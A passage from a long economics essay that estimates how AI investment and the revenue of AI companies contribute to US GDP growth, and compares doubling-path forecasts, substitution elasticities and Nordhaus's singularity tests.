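Pantheon's estimate, which Fortune (2025) reported in August, uses an earlier figure of 1.1 percent for total growth. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment, after subtracting imports, contributed around 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025, though their rounded quarterly figures come to about 15 percent. Either share is high for spending that makes up 4 percent of the economy, but far below 92 percent.

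Furman added in the same post that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that growth elsewhere could, very roughly, have made up about half of what the boom contributed. On his numbers, the economy would then have grown by about 0.8 percent instead of 0.1. People who repeated the 92 percent figure mostly left this out.

The 2026 data provide some evidence for his caveat. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers because data centers have hired them, and notes that investment in other structures has been falling since the start of 2025. Many economists also blame AI spending for most of the roughly one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury rate over the past year, though Baker is not sure they are right. But AI may also have raised spending elsewhere, since Baker attributes much of the growth in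 consumption to stock market gains, which he credits largely to AI.

Furman's offset is too large to apply in full after subtracting imports. Half of 1.5 points is 0.75, more than the 0.45 points that remain, so the full offset would mean that the boom had reduced growth. That seems unlikely, because buying servers made abroad doesn't take construction workers away from American housing. AI investment probably raised growth in the first half of 2025 by a few tenths of a point, perhaps half a point, and nobody can estimate it much more precisely.

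### When the building stops

Investment adds to the growth rate only while it is rising. If the domestic part of AI investment goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, the increase adds about one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 2 percent, GDP remains higher but growth gets no further boost. If it drops back to 1 percent, the decline subtracts a point from growth.

Services work differently because a finished data center keeps producing. A hypothetical data center costs $100 million, including $60 million of imported equipment. From its second year, it sells $50 million of computing a year to households and foreign customers and, for simplicity, has no running costs.

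| Year | Domestic building work | Computing services | GDP above its old path | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | 0 | $40m | +$40m |
| 2 | 0 | $50m | $50m | +$10m |
| 3 | 0 | $50m | $50m | 0 |

If the data center finds no customers, GDP is $40 million higher in the first year and back on its old path in the second. If it finds customers, the gain lasts but stops adding to growth unless sales keep increasing. Only growing output of AI services can behave like the doubling sector in the time formula.

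Carpinelli and colleagues expect services to take over soon. They estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. In October 2025, cloud companies were quoting rents of $6.6 to $10.1 million a year for one. At those prices, a fully rented rack would earn back its cost in five to eight months. Allowing for discounts, breakdowns and overheads, they estimate about a year, and infer that the yearly revenue from new data centers should be of the same order as the investment in them.

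So far the revenue of AI companies doesn't support this. Epoch AI puts the worldwide generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, about half of what American companies spend on computing equipment alone. Much of the new computing goes to training, free chatbots and the technology companies' own products, none of which earns rent from an outside customer. Carpinelli and colleagues also assume that most AI services go to final users, because businesses were only beginning to adopt them. This assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic, whose strength is in sales to businesses, has overtaken OpenAI. The more AI that businesses buy, the more its effect on GDP depends on whether they produce more with it, as with the insurance broker.

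The accounts show signs of growing output as well as a construction boom. According to Apricitas, the output of the computing infrastructure industry, which includes the data centers that train and run AI models, rose by more than 15 percent in a year and contributed 0.57 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025. Technology investment, after subtracting imports, contributed 0.2 points in the same quarter. The two figures can't be added because they come from different breakdowns of GDP, one by industry and the other by type of spending. The industry figure also includes a lot of conventional web hosting and storage.

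To see whether the customers of those data centers are producing more, Soto and colleagues compare labor productivity across three groups of industries with different exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, with no clear break since AI arrived. The researchers conclude that the economy is still in a buildout phase.

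### AI companies' revenue as a share of GDP

The starting share for the time formula should therefore come from AI services, for which company revenue is the most recent evidence. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, 20 percent less than the company had hoped for. Adding Anthropic's $68 billion brings the total to $118 billion. If nominal GDP has grown by about 5 percent a year since 2025, it is now around $32.5 trillion, and the two companies' revenue equals 0.36 percent of it. The whole generative AI market of nearly $200 billion would be about 0.6 percent.

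A single AI company's revenue is far larger than its value added. Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses of $17.5 billion exceeded its revenue, and Nolan reports that even excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, its operating margin was 15 percent. Anthropic spent much of the other 85 percent of its revenue on computing from other companies.

The gap between revenue and value added is smaller for the AI sector as a whole. The cloud company that rents computing to Anthropic is also part of the sector, so its value added counts. The chips it uses are capital equipment, which statisticians don't deduct as an intermediate input. They deduct mainly electricity and other supplies from outside the sector. The sector's revenue from outside customers is therefore a reasonable guide to its value added, as long as the rented computing isn't counted twice.

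Double counting of that kind may partly explain why AI adds much less to economic activity than larger revenue figures suggest. Goldman Sachs calculated in September 2025 that revenue at American providers of AI infrastructure had risen by $400 billion since 2022, but that AI had lifted real economic activity by only $160 billion. Official statistics had recorded about $45 billion of this, according to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*. Goldman explains the unrecorded $115 billion, according to Fortune (2025), by noting that intermediate inputs reach GDP only when someone buys the final product. That can delay the recording of a chip in a warehouse, but it can't delay the recording of AI services for long, because businesses use them as they buy them. Epoch AI's account of Nvidia seems a better explanation, because its estimate of the missing value,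 around $30 billion a quarter in 2025, is about the right size.

Payments from foreign customers count toward US GDP as exports if a data center in the United States does the work, but not if one in Ireland or Japan does. We don't know how either company divides its computing between US and foreign data centers, but Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If the two companies' computing were spread the same way, roughly half of their revenue, or 0.18 percent of GDP, would reflect US production. This estimate is low because the work of American researchers and engineers counts toward US GDP wherever the servers are.

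### The years those shares imply

Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which also counts training and free services, was 0.8 percent of the economy in 2025. The table starts from a share of about 2.1 percent, which is what it would be now if it has doubled every year since the middle of 2025. As before, the sector doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. The columns show how many years after December 2026 the sector becomes large enough for each milestone.

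| Starting share | One point of extra growth | Total growth of 10% | Half the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (half of the two companies' revenue) | 2.6 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 0.36% (all of it) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.6% (generative AI market) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 2.1% (AI GDP, carried forward) | already passed | 2.1 | 5.7 |

On these assumptions, the first twelve-month period with a full percentage point of extra growth begins by mid-2029 and may already have begun. Growth reaches 10 percent between early 2029 and late 2032.

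The bottom row also implies that AI will add about two percentage points to GDP growth over the coming year. That would be easy to notice if it all appeared in the official figures, but it may not. Free chatbots have no price for BEA to record, and AI that businesses buy may only replace value added elsewhere.

The investment shares don't belong in this table. About half of the 1.4 percent for computing infrastructure is the ordinary computing investment of the years before the boom, and doubling the equipment part would raise imports by nearly as much, so another doubling wouldn't necessarily add well over a point to growth within a year.

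## Can the doubling last long enough?

The dates in the last table hold only if the AI sector keeps doubling every year. A sector's contribution to growth is its share of GDP times its growth rate, which equals the yearly increase in its output divided by GDP. The contribution therefore rises only if that increase grows faster than GDP. In a $32.5 trillion economy, a sector whose output rises by $100 billion every year contributes 0.3 percentage points in the first year and slightly less each year after, because GDP keeps growing.

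### Three paths with the same first year

Suppose a sector doubles in its first year. With constant growth, every later doubling also takes a year. With slowing growth, the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. With linear growth, the sector adds the same dollar amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The years needed for n doublings are

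- constant growth: n
- slowing growth: (1.43ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.43
- linear growth: 2ⁿ − 1

The table applies this to a sector that starts at 0.3 percent of the economy. For simplicity, the share column leaves out growth in the rest of the economy.

| Doublings | Share reached | Constant growth | Slowing growth | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 3 years | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8.8% | 5 years | 11.5 years | 31 years |
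| 8 | 44% | 8 years | 38 years | 255 years |

Slowdowns of this size are normal. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies show growth rates falling by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue, once revenue passes $50 million. A fall of a half with each doubling means growth is linear. The slowdown in the table's slowing path is slightly milder than this range.

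The paths are hard to tell apart early on. After two years, the sector is 4 times its starting size with constant growth, 3.3 times with slowing growth and 3 times with linear growth. OpenAI's annualized revenue can differ by more than the gaps between these multiples, depending on how the company books its cloud sales. After five years, however, the multiples are 32, 9.3 and 6.

The contributions to total growth diverge sooner. They are in percentage points, calculated with the same starting share and 2 percent annual growth in the rest of the economy.

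| Path | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 0.30 | 1.14 | 4.26 | 56 |
| Slowing growth | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Linear growth | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On the slowing path, extra growth peaks at 0.97 percentage points after about 19 years, just short of one point. The sector's share peaks at 39 percent of the economy after almost a century. Reaching one point is therefore less certain than the small number of doublings suggests. By the time a slowing sector is large enough to add a point at its earlier growth rate, its growth has slowed, so it needs to be larger still.

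Slower growth also makes the starting share matter far more. With constant doubling, starting a forecast from the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (0.36 percent of GDP) instead of the whole generative AI market (0.6 percent) delays the one-point milestone by less than a year. On the slowing path, reaching the milestone takes about 10 years from the lower share and 2.7 years from the higher one, so the choice of starting share could move the forecast date from this decade to the next.

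### A ceiling on the share

Growth might also fade with time instead of size, for example because the easiest improvements come early. Suppose the growth gap starts at Δ and shrinks at a continuously compounded rate k, so that after t years it is Δe^(−kt). The logarithm of the odds rises each year by that year's gap. Adding up all the future gaps gives a finite total:

largest possible rise in ln(odds) = Δ ÷ k

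For a sector to grow from 0.3 percent of the economy to half, its odds must rise 332-fold, and the logarithm of 332 is 5.81. A sector that begins by doubling yearly while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent has a gap of 0.673. It can reach half the economy only if k is below 0.673 ÷ 5.81, or 0.116. At that rate, the gap takes six years to halve. If the gap halves any faster, the sector never reaches half the economy.

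| Time for the gap to halve | Highest share ever reached | Highest extra growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 5.3% | 0.5 |
| 4 years | 13% | 0.9 |
| 6 years | 51% | 3.3 |
| 8 years | 88% | 8.5 |

Extra growth here is continuously compounded. In the four-year row, the sector would still be growing by 43 percent a year after four years and by 21 percent after eight, which few industries have ever managed, but it would never add a full percentage point to total growth. With a halving time of eight years instead of four, it would take over most of the economy.

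### Two extrapolations from 2025

Forecasters disagreed in 2025 about which path AI would follow. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks when AI will be able to do all the work people can do remotely. Americans in such jobs earn about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil multiplies this by four to get a world total of about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs. The forecast date is the year AI revenue reaches $20 trillion.

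For the revenue trend, Erdil used Nvidia, which publishes quarterly figures and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Extending its growth of roughly one doubling a year without any slowdown gave a date seven or eight years away. But Nvidia's annualized revenue had been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter, and extending that line gave a wait of centuries. Erdil found this too pessimistic and thought the most plausible path lay between the two, with the growth rate falling by around 30 percent per doubling. The exact percentage mattered little, since any real slowdown from the exponential trend would push the date back by decades.

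The internet is the main precedent. Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed about tenfold. Revenue was still below $10 trillion in 2025. Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000 after adjusting for inflation.

The internet's path doesn't match the smooth slowdown in the table, however. It was closer to constant growth for ten doublings, followed by a sudden break. A forecaster in 1999 could have fitted a nearly straight line to the logarithm of revenue and found no sign of the break. The boom ended when internet revenue was $800 billion, equal to roughly 2 percent of world output, just as another yearly doubling would have begun to show in global growth.

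A reply to Erdil from the same year extrapolates the revenue of AI companies instead and reaches a much earlier date. It starts with $20 billion of revenue in 2025, half of it in the United States, after two and a half years in which revenue roughly tripled annually. It assumes that AI's effect on GDP is ten times its revenue, because customers gain much more from AI than they pay for it. For AI to account for 20 percent of US GDP, or about $6 trillion, American revenue would have to reach $600 billion. If revenue keeps tripling each year, that 60-fold increase takes 3.7 years and ends in the first half of 2029.

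On that path, two thirds of the final year's revenue is new that year, so most of the effect on GDP would also arrive in the last year. The reply forecasts total growth of around 10 percent by then. The multiplier of ten is little more than a guess, but the date is not very sensitive to it. With a multiplier of three, the same calculation gives a date about a year later. Without any multiplier, $600 billion would be only 2 percent of GDP.

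The two extrapolations differ less than their dates suggest. The reply's requires 5.9 doublings and assumes 1.6 a year, while Erdil's requires seven or eight and assumes one a year before allowing for a slowdown. The reply gives its fast path only about a 35 percent chance and says growth will probably slow. Erdil gives about a 30 percent chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years, with a median estimate of 20 years. Neither treats a straight-line extrapolation as the most likely outcome, but they disagree about what would make growth depart from it.

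### What would slow the growth

Growth usually slows because a company runs out of new customers. Sales of a finished product follow an S-curve, growing quickly while people discover it and slowly once most people who want it have it. According to the reply, AI is different because its revenue grows mostly through improvements in the technology, which have no particular reason to stop until investment or computing runs out. The reply suggests that chip factories could reach their limits around 2029. It also lists reasons why assuming a constant growth rate could be too cautious, such as the possibility that AI systems speed up their own adoption.

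Erdil accepts that a feedback loop could eventually overcome the slowdown. If AI automated much of the economy, the additional output could pay for more chips and factories, which would support more AI. But the loop can't start until automation is broad, so it can't keep growth fast before then. Erdil thinks automating only AI research would not be enough, because researchers also need real-world data and computing for experiments. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and sees about a 10 percent chance that, within the decade, progress in algorithms speeds up tenfold for at least a few months without much additional computing.

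Revenue per chip also supported the cautious view. In early 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent of computing power. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much better. Revenue had grown only as fast as the supply of chips, and Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic change before broad automation. This part of the argument has not held up well. In 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than the computing power of the AI chips sold. The two companies may have taken a larger share of the world's chips, but they have probably also earned more from each one.

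You and Bye combine the two views by suggesting that growth comes from a series of S-curves. Each time the models pass an important threshold, a new group of customers finds them useful, and revenue rises quickly until that group is served. ChatGPT set off one such rise. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, after which its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, seem to have set off another around the end of 2025. On this account, the growth rate depends on how many thresholds remain and how close together they come, and a revenue chart gives almost no information about either.

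Revenue could still grow through adoption alone, up to a point. You and Bye argue that if the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and the models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would be fewer than two more doublings, over an unknown number of years.

### Revenue through late 2026

Company forecasts made around the end of 2025 already assumed a slowdown. OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026, and Anthropic expected a rise from $4.7 billion to more than $15 billion, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*. But Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.

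Corporate history offered little reason to expect such fast growth. Epoch AI found that only seven American companies in fifty years had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within a decade, The Decoder reports. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualized revenue is a looser measure than a full year's sales, but by that measure Anthropic achieved most of the same increase in ten months.

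Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total for the two companies to $131 billion at the end of October. The earlier figures in the table come from You and Bye.

| Period | Combined annualized revenue | Months to double at that pace | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1bn to $6.5bn | 7.4 | $0.4bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn to $30bn | 5.4 | $2.0bn |
| January–March 2026 | $30bn to $55bn | 3.4 | $8.3bn |
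| April–July 2026 | $55bn to $105bn | 4.3 | $12.5bn |
| August–October 2026 | $105bn to $131bn | 9.4 | $8.7bn |

Revenue doubled almost exactly six times in the 34 months from the start of 2024 to October 2026. On the constant path, where every doubling takes as long as the first (7.4 months), six doublings would have taken 44 months. They would have taken almost 11 years on the slowing path and 39 years with linear growth. A forecast made at the start of 2024 that assumed a normal slowdown would therefore have been far too low.

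In the last row, the pace from August to October would multiply revenue about 2.4-fold in a year, which is still more than a doubling but far below the spring pace. Much of the doubt about future growth concerns OpenAI. Its revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore, and then stayed flat through October and November. Forlini attributes this partly to the poor reception of the company's GPT-6.2 model and describes strong competition for business customers. The sector could keep growing even if OpenAI stalls, because customers who leave it can buy from Anthropic or Google.

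OpenAI's growth had already been slowing gently. Fortune (2026) reports that its annualized revenue rose from roughly $6 billion to more than $20 billion during 2025. If revenue is as flat in December as in the previous two months, it will have grown about 2.5-fold in 2026, down from 3.3-fold in 2025. The growth rate would then be falling by around 15 percent per doubling, half as fast as on the slowing path.

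Anthropic's record is more erratic. Price cuts explain little of its third-quarter slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced that quarter's revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52 percent instead of 47. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October's figure of $81 billion supports him, since it is 19 percent above the third-quarter average of $68 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that Anthropic warns investors its growth may slow sharply, but this is weak evidence because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to include such warnings.

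So far, Nvidia's growth has not slowed over a full year. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 103 percent from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Its annualized revenue rose by about $59 billion per quarter, three times the increase in the linear trend of 2023 to 2025. That rules out the linear path for this period but barely distinguishes between the other two paths. If Nvidia had been doubling yearly in April 2025 and had then followed the slowing path, its revenue would have grown about 80 percent over the past year, not far from the actual 103 percent.

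Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a rise of 12 percent, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the forecast covers an extra week and assumes no sales of data center computing to China. Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent in the latest quarter, though Nvidia could beat its forecast. Its sales also measure what other companies are willing to invest, which can exceed what their customers will pay for AI.

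### Which path fits so far

Up to mid-2026, constant growth fits AI companies' revenue better than either slower path, and actual growth was accelerating. The figures since January 2026 fit a slowdown, but they don't establish how severe it is. Taken at face value, the last three rows of the table show additions of $8.3 billion, $12.5 billion and $8.7 billion per month, which looks roughly linear.

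That impression depends on the date assigned to the $105 billion total, which combines a figure for Anthropic from the end of July with one for OpenAI from late August. If the total is dated to the end of August, the monthly additions become $8 billion, $10 billion and $13 billion, and the doubling times become 3.4, 5.4 and 6.3 months. The slowing path, starting from 3.4 months, would have given 3.4, 4.9 and 7.0 months, which is close. You and Bye warn against taking their calculations within 2026 literally, for much the same reason. OpenAI will not say how it calculates its annualized revenue, and Forlini notes that such a figure can be based on a single day's sales.

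Earlier signs of a slowdown have also been false alarms. OpenAI's growth slowed sharply after 2023, but combined growth sped up in 2025. Epoch AI later fitted trends to each company's revenue and found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed in July 2025, from about tenfold a year to sevenfold; a model with the break fit moderately better than one without. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A slowdown seen over three months, when OpenAI had a disappointing product, could easily be another pause between S-curves.

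The combined growth rates cover two complete years and most of a third. That is enough to reject a large early slowdown, but it provides almost no evidence about the eighth doubling. The break in the internet's growth came after ten doublings, a longer run than AI has had since the start of 2024.

A slowdown now would start from much higher revenue than one in 2025, which changes both of the 2025 forecasts. The 2029 date requires about $1.2 trillion of worldwide revenue, if half of it is still American. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is 3.2 doublings below that. If every doubling takes 9.4 months, as at the pace of August to October, they reach it in the spring of 2029. The date holds despite the slowdown because revenue was already above the original trend. If the next doubling takes 9.4 months and growth then falls by 30 percent per doubling, the date becomes late 2030. If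 the two companies keep adding $8.7 billion a month, it becomes 2037. The tenfold multiplier remains untested in all three cases.

The forecast date for reaching Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion has also moved earlier. If the first doubling took a year, seven doublings on the slowing path would have taken 26 years, until 2051. Nvidia now earns an annualized $463 billion or so and has about five and a half doublings left. If the next one takes a year and the slowdown begins now, Nvidia would reach the threshold in about 2040. A year and a half without much slowdown has therefore made the forecast date eleven years earlier, even though the forecast still assumes the same slowdown in future doublings.

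The companies' own plans are more modest than either constant path. In February 2026, OpenAI was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030, according to Fortune. Reaching that from $50 billion at the end of 2026 requires growth of about 60 percent a year, close to what the slowing path would give. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, but EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur only $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread over four years, that is about $110 billion a year, roughly one and a half times the company's current operating expenses. Neither company has yet contracted or publicly planned for enough doublings to make AI a large part of the economy, though both have underestimated their growth before.

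## Does the rest of the economy hold the share down?

If AI companies double their output and customers want only a little more AI, the price falls until the extra output sells, and spending on AI may not rise. A hospital with unlimited AI still needs nurses, beds and electricity. Whether AI's share of the economy keeps rising therefore depends on how fast its output grows and how easily AI can replace other things.

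### What a gain in one sector is worth

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when one sector becomes slightly more productive, the percentage rise in total output equals the sector's percentage productivity gain times the ratio of its sales to GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that this holds in any perfectly competitive economy, however complicated its supply chains and however hard the sector's product is to replace.

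Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services to law firms and finds a way to produce 1 percent more with the same staff and computers. The extra output is worth $1 at current prices, so GDP rises by about $1, even though the service is an intermediate input. If the law firms don't need more AI, the company can serve them with fewer resources, freeing the rest for other businesses. The GDP gain is proportional to the company's sales rather than its value added, because a gain at one stage of production benefits every later stage. If the company buys $60 of computing from a cloud company that also becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by another $0.60.

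A company that doubles its output by buying twice as many chips and hiring twice as many people has taken resources that could have produced something else, and has not become more productive in this sense.

The theorem applies only to small changes, because a large change also alters the sector's weight. Oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980 as oil became scarce, so a further loss of the same size did about four times as much damage in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that allowing for such effects almost triples the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. When something hard to replace becomes abundant instead, its weight falls, and each further gain is worth less than the last.

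Users can also gain more than the theorem predicts when they find new uses or new suppliers. Baqaee and several co-authors found that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs fell by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of suppliers added. In a perfectly competitive economy the effect would be zero. They attribute about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018 to changes of this kind. AI companies that open up new kinds of service could have a similar effect, though we can't infer its size from the Belgian figure. Some of AI's benefits, such as those from free chatbots, have no price, and GDP mostly leaves them out.

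Gains can also arrive late, because companies have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes an investment phase, when companies bear costs before there is any measurable output, followed by a harvest phase. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the United States is moving into the harvest phase because, by his analysis, productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He added that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend. Soto and colleagues found no clear break in productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, which supports his caution.

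### The share law with imperfect substitutes

To see how AI's weight changes as its output grows, we need to describe how buyers combine AI with everything else. Economists often use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other things, buyers increase the quantity of AI they use, relative to other things, by σ percent. With A for AI's real output, R for the real output of the rest and α for the importance of AI, total output is

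Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, each price equals the value of one more unit. Working this out for both parts and dividing one by the other gives

relative price of AI = α/(1 − α) × (A/R)^(−1/σ)

Multiplying the relative price by the relative quantity, A/R, gives AI's odds in current prices:

odds = α/(1 − α) × (A/R)^((σ−1)/σ)

If α is constant, it follows that

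growth rate of the odds = (σ − 1)/σ × real growth gap

When AI is a perfect substitute for everything else, σ is infinite, the fraction equals 1 and the simple law from the beginning holds. With σ = 2 the odds rise half as fast, and with σ = 1.25 a fifth as fast. At σ = 1 AI's share stays the same, because its price falls exactly as fast as its relative quantity grows. When σ is below 1, AI and everything else are complements, and AI's share shrinks as its output grows.

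The table shows how this changes the waiting times if AI's real output doubles every year, the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and AI starts at 0.3 percent of the economy.

| σ | Yearly change in AI's relative price | Years until one point of extra growth | Years until half the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | −13% | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| 2 | −29% | 4.2 | 17 |
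| 1.25 | −42% | 11 | 43 |
| 1 | −49% | never | never |
| 0.5 | −74% | never | never |

These delays apply only to forecasts based on real output. Revenue growth already includes the fall in price, so a forecaster who starts from a yearly doubling of revenue should not lower that growth rate again for imperfect substitution. The elasticity still matters for such a forecast because it helps determine how long revenue can keep doubling.

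The same function shows how far the effect of a large change can be from the estimate given by Hulten's theorem. Suppose AI starts at 0.8 percent of the economy, its real output rises 16-fold, and nothing else changes. Multiplying the share by the 1,500 percent increase gives a gain of 12 percent, which is correct only for perfect substitutes.

| σ | Gain in total output | AI's share afterward |
|---|---|---|
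| Perfect substitutes | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 1.25 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.001% |

For a small sector with σ above 1, the function also implies that the total benefit of having AI is about σ/(σ − 1) times what buyers spend on it. This multiplier is the inverse of the fraction in the share law. A sector that is hard to replace, with σ close to 1, is therefore worth much more than its revenue, but its revenue grows much more slowly than its output. The tenfold multiplier in the 2025 reply to Erdil would require σ to be about 1.11, and AI's real odds would then grow ten times as fast as its odds in current prices.

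### What is the elasticity for AI?

The figures for 2025 seem to imply an elasticity, σ, of about 1.35. Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI's nominal gap at 0.85 and its real gap at 3.30, and σ has that value if (σ − 1)/σ equals 0.85 ÷ 3.30, or 0.26. With that elasticity, a sector whose real output doubled every year would take 33 years to grow from 0.3 percent of the economy to half.

This is weak evidence, first because the result depends on the unit of output. Counting raw computing instead of quality-adjusted AI barely changes the nominal gap but reduces the real gap to about 1.1, which puts σ near 4. Counting only inference, where the quality adjustment is largest, gives a σ of about 1.3.

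The calculation also assumes that α stayed constant, meaning customers bought more AI only because it became cheaper. But many people and companies started using AI in 2025 because they had just heard of it, or because it could do something new. If this kind of adoption would have doubled AI's odds at constant prices, only 0.16 of the nominal gap is left for falling prices to explain, and σ is about 1.05. If it would have multiplied the odds by more than 2.3, σ is below 1 and AI is a complement to the rest of the economy. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the 2025 data are consistent with an elasticity above or below the critical value.

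Earlier technologies give some indication of what is normal. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. The loss reduced growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Baqaee and Farhi found a larger effect from Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with little productivity growth take a rising share of spending. This shift lowered American productivity growth by a cumulative 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

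Information technology was a partial exception. In Nordhaus's data, the combined share of telecommunications, internet services, computers and similar products rose in every period while their prices fell. But he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand when he compared the six categories with one another.

Besides the sum of exponentials, Hanson fitted a version of his long-run growth model in which the modes of growth combine through a constant-elasticity function. The function's power plays the same role as (σ − 1)/σ in the share law, and a power of 1 gives a simple sum. He estimates a power of 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the Industrial Revolution. The transition to farming was sharp, and Hanson attributes its power above 1 to farming's competition with hunting for the same land and labor. The transition to industry was much smoother because, in his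 terms, industry complemented farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

In this version, industry doubles every 6.3 years and farming every 909. If the two outputs were simply added, industry would go from 1 percent of output to half in 42 years, but with a power of 0.094 it takes almost 450. That power corresponds to σ of about 1.10, so industry and farming were still weak substitutes by the usual definition. If AI had the same elasticity with the rest of the economy and its real output doubled every year, it would go from 0.3 percent of output to half in about 92 years.

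Hanson preferred this version, but it fits only slightly better than the sum, with an average error of 1.7 percent instead of 1.8, and it predicted twentieth-century growth less well. The fit suggests that a new sector can transform an economy while complementing the old one, but the exact elasticity deserves little weight.

### Nordhaus's growth singularity

Nordhaus also asked what would happen if information technology could substitute for labor in production. He calls the point after which economic growth rises extremely fast the "Singularity", and in his calculations he places it where growth passes 20 percent a year. Here σ is the elasticity between capital and labor, which can differ from the elasticity between AI and other purchases.

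If buyers shift their spending toward a fast sector, total growth rises toward that sector's growth rate but not beyond it. Production is different because output can become new capital. Suppose companies invest a constant fraction of output in information capital, which becomes more productive each year. With σ above 1, this capital earns a rising share of income. Eventually output and investment grow nearly in proportion to capital, while each new unit of capital is more productive than the last. The growth rate then rises without limit, even though the technology improves at a constant rate.

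In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital's productivity improves by 10 percent a year and σ is 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades, then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 percent a year, although labor's share of income approaches zero. With σ below 1, the same technology shrinks capital's share, and growth falls toward the growth rate of the labor force.

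Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether the United States was on the first path and applied them to data through about 2015.

| Test | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
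| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Extending the trend in capital's share gave a date around 2100, give or take 20 years, and extending the trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

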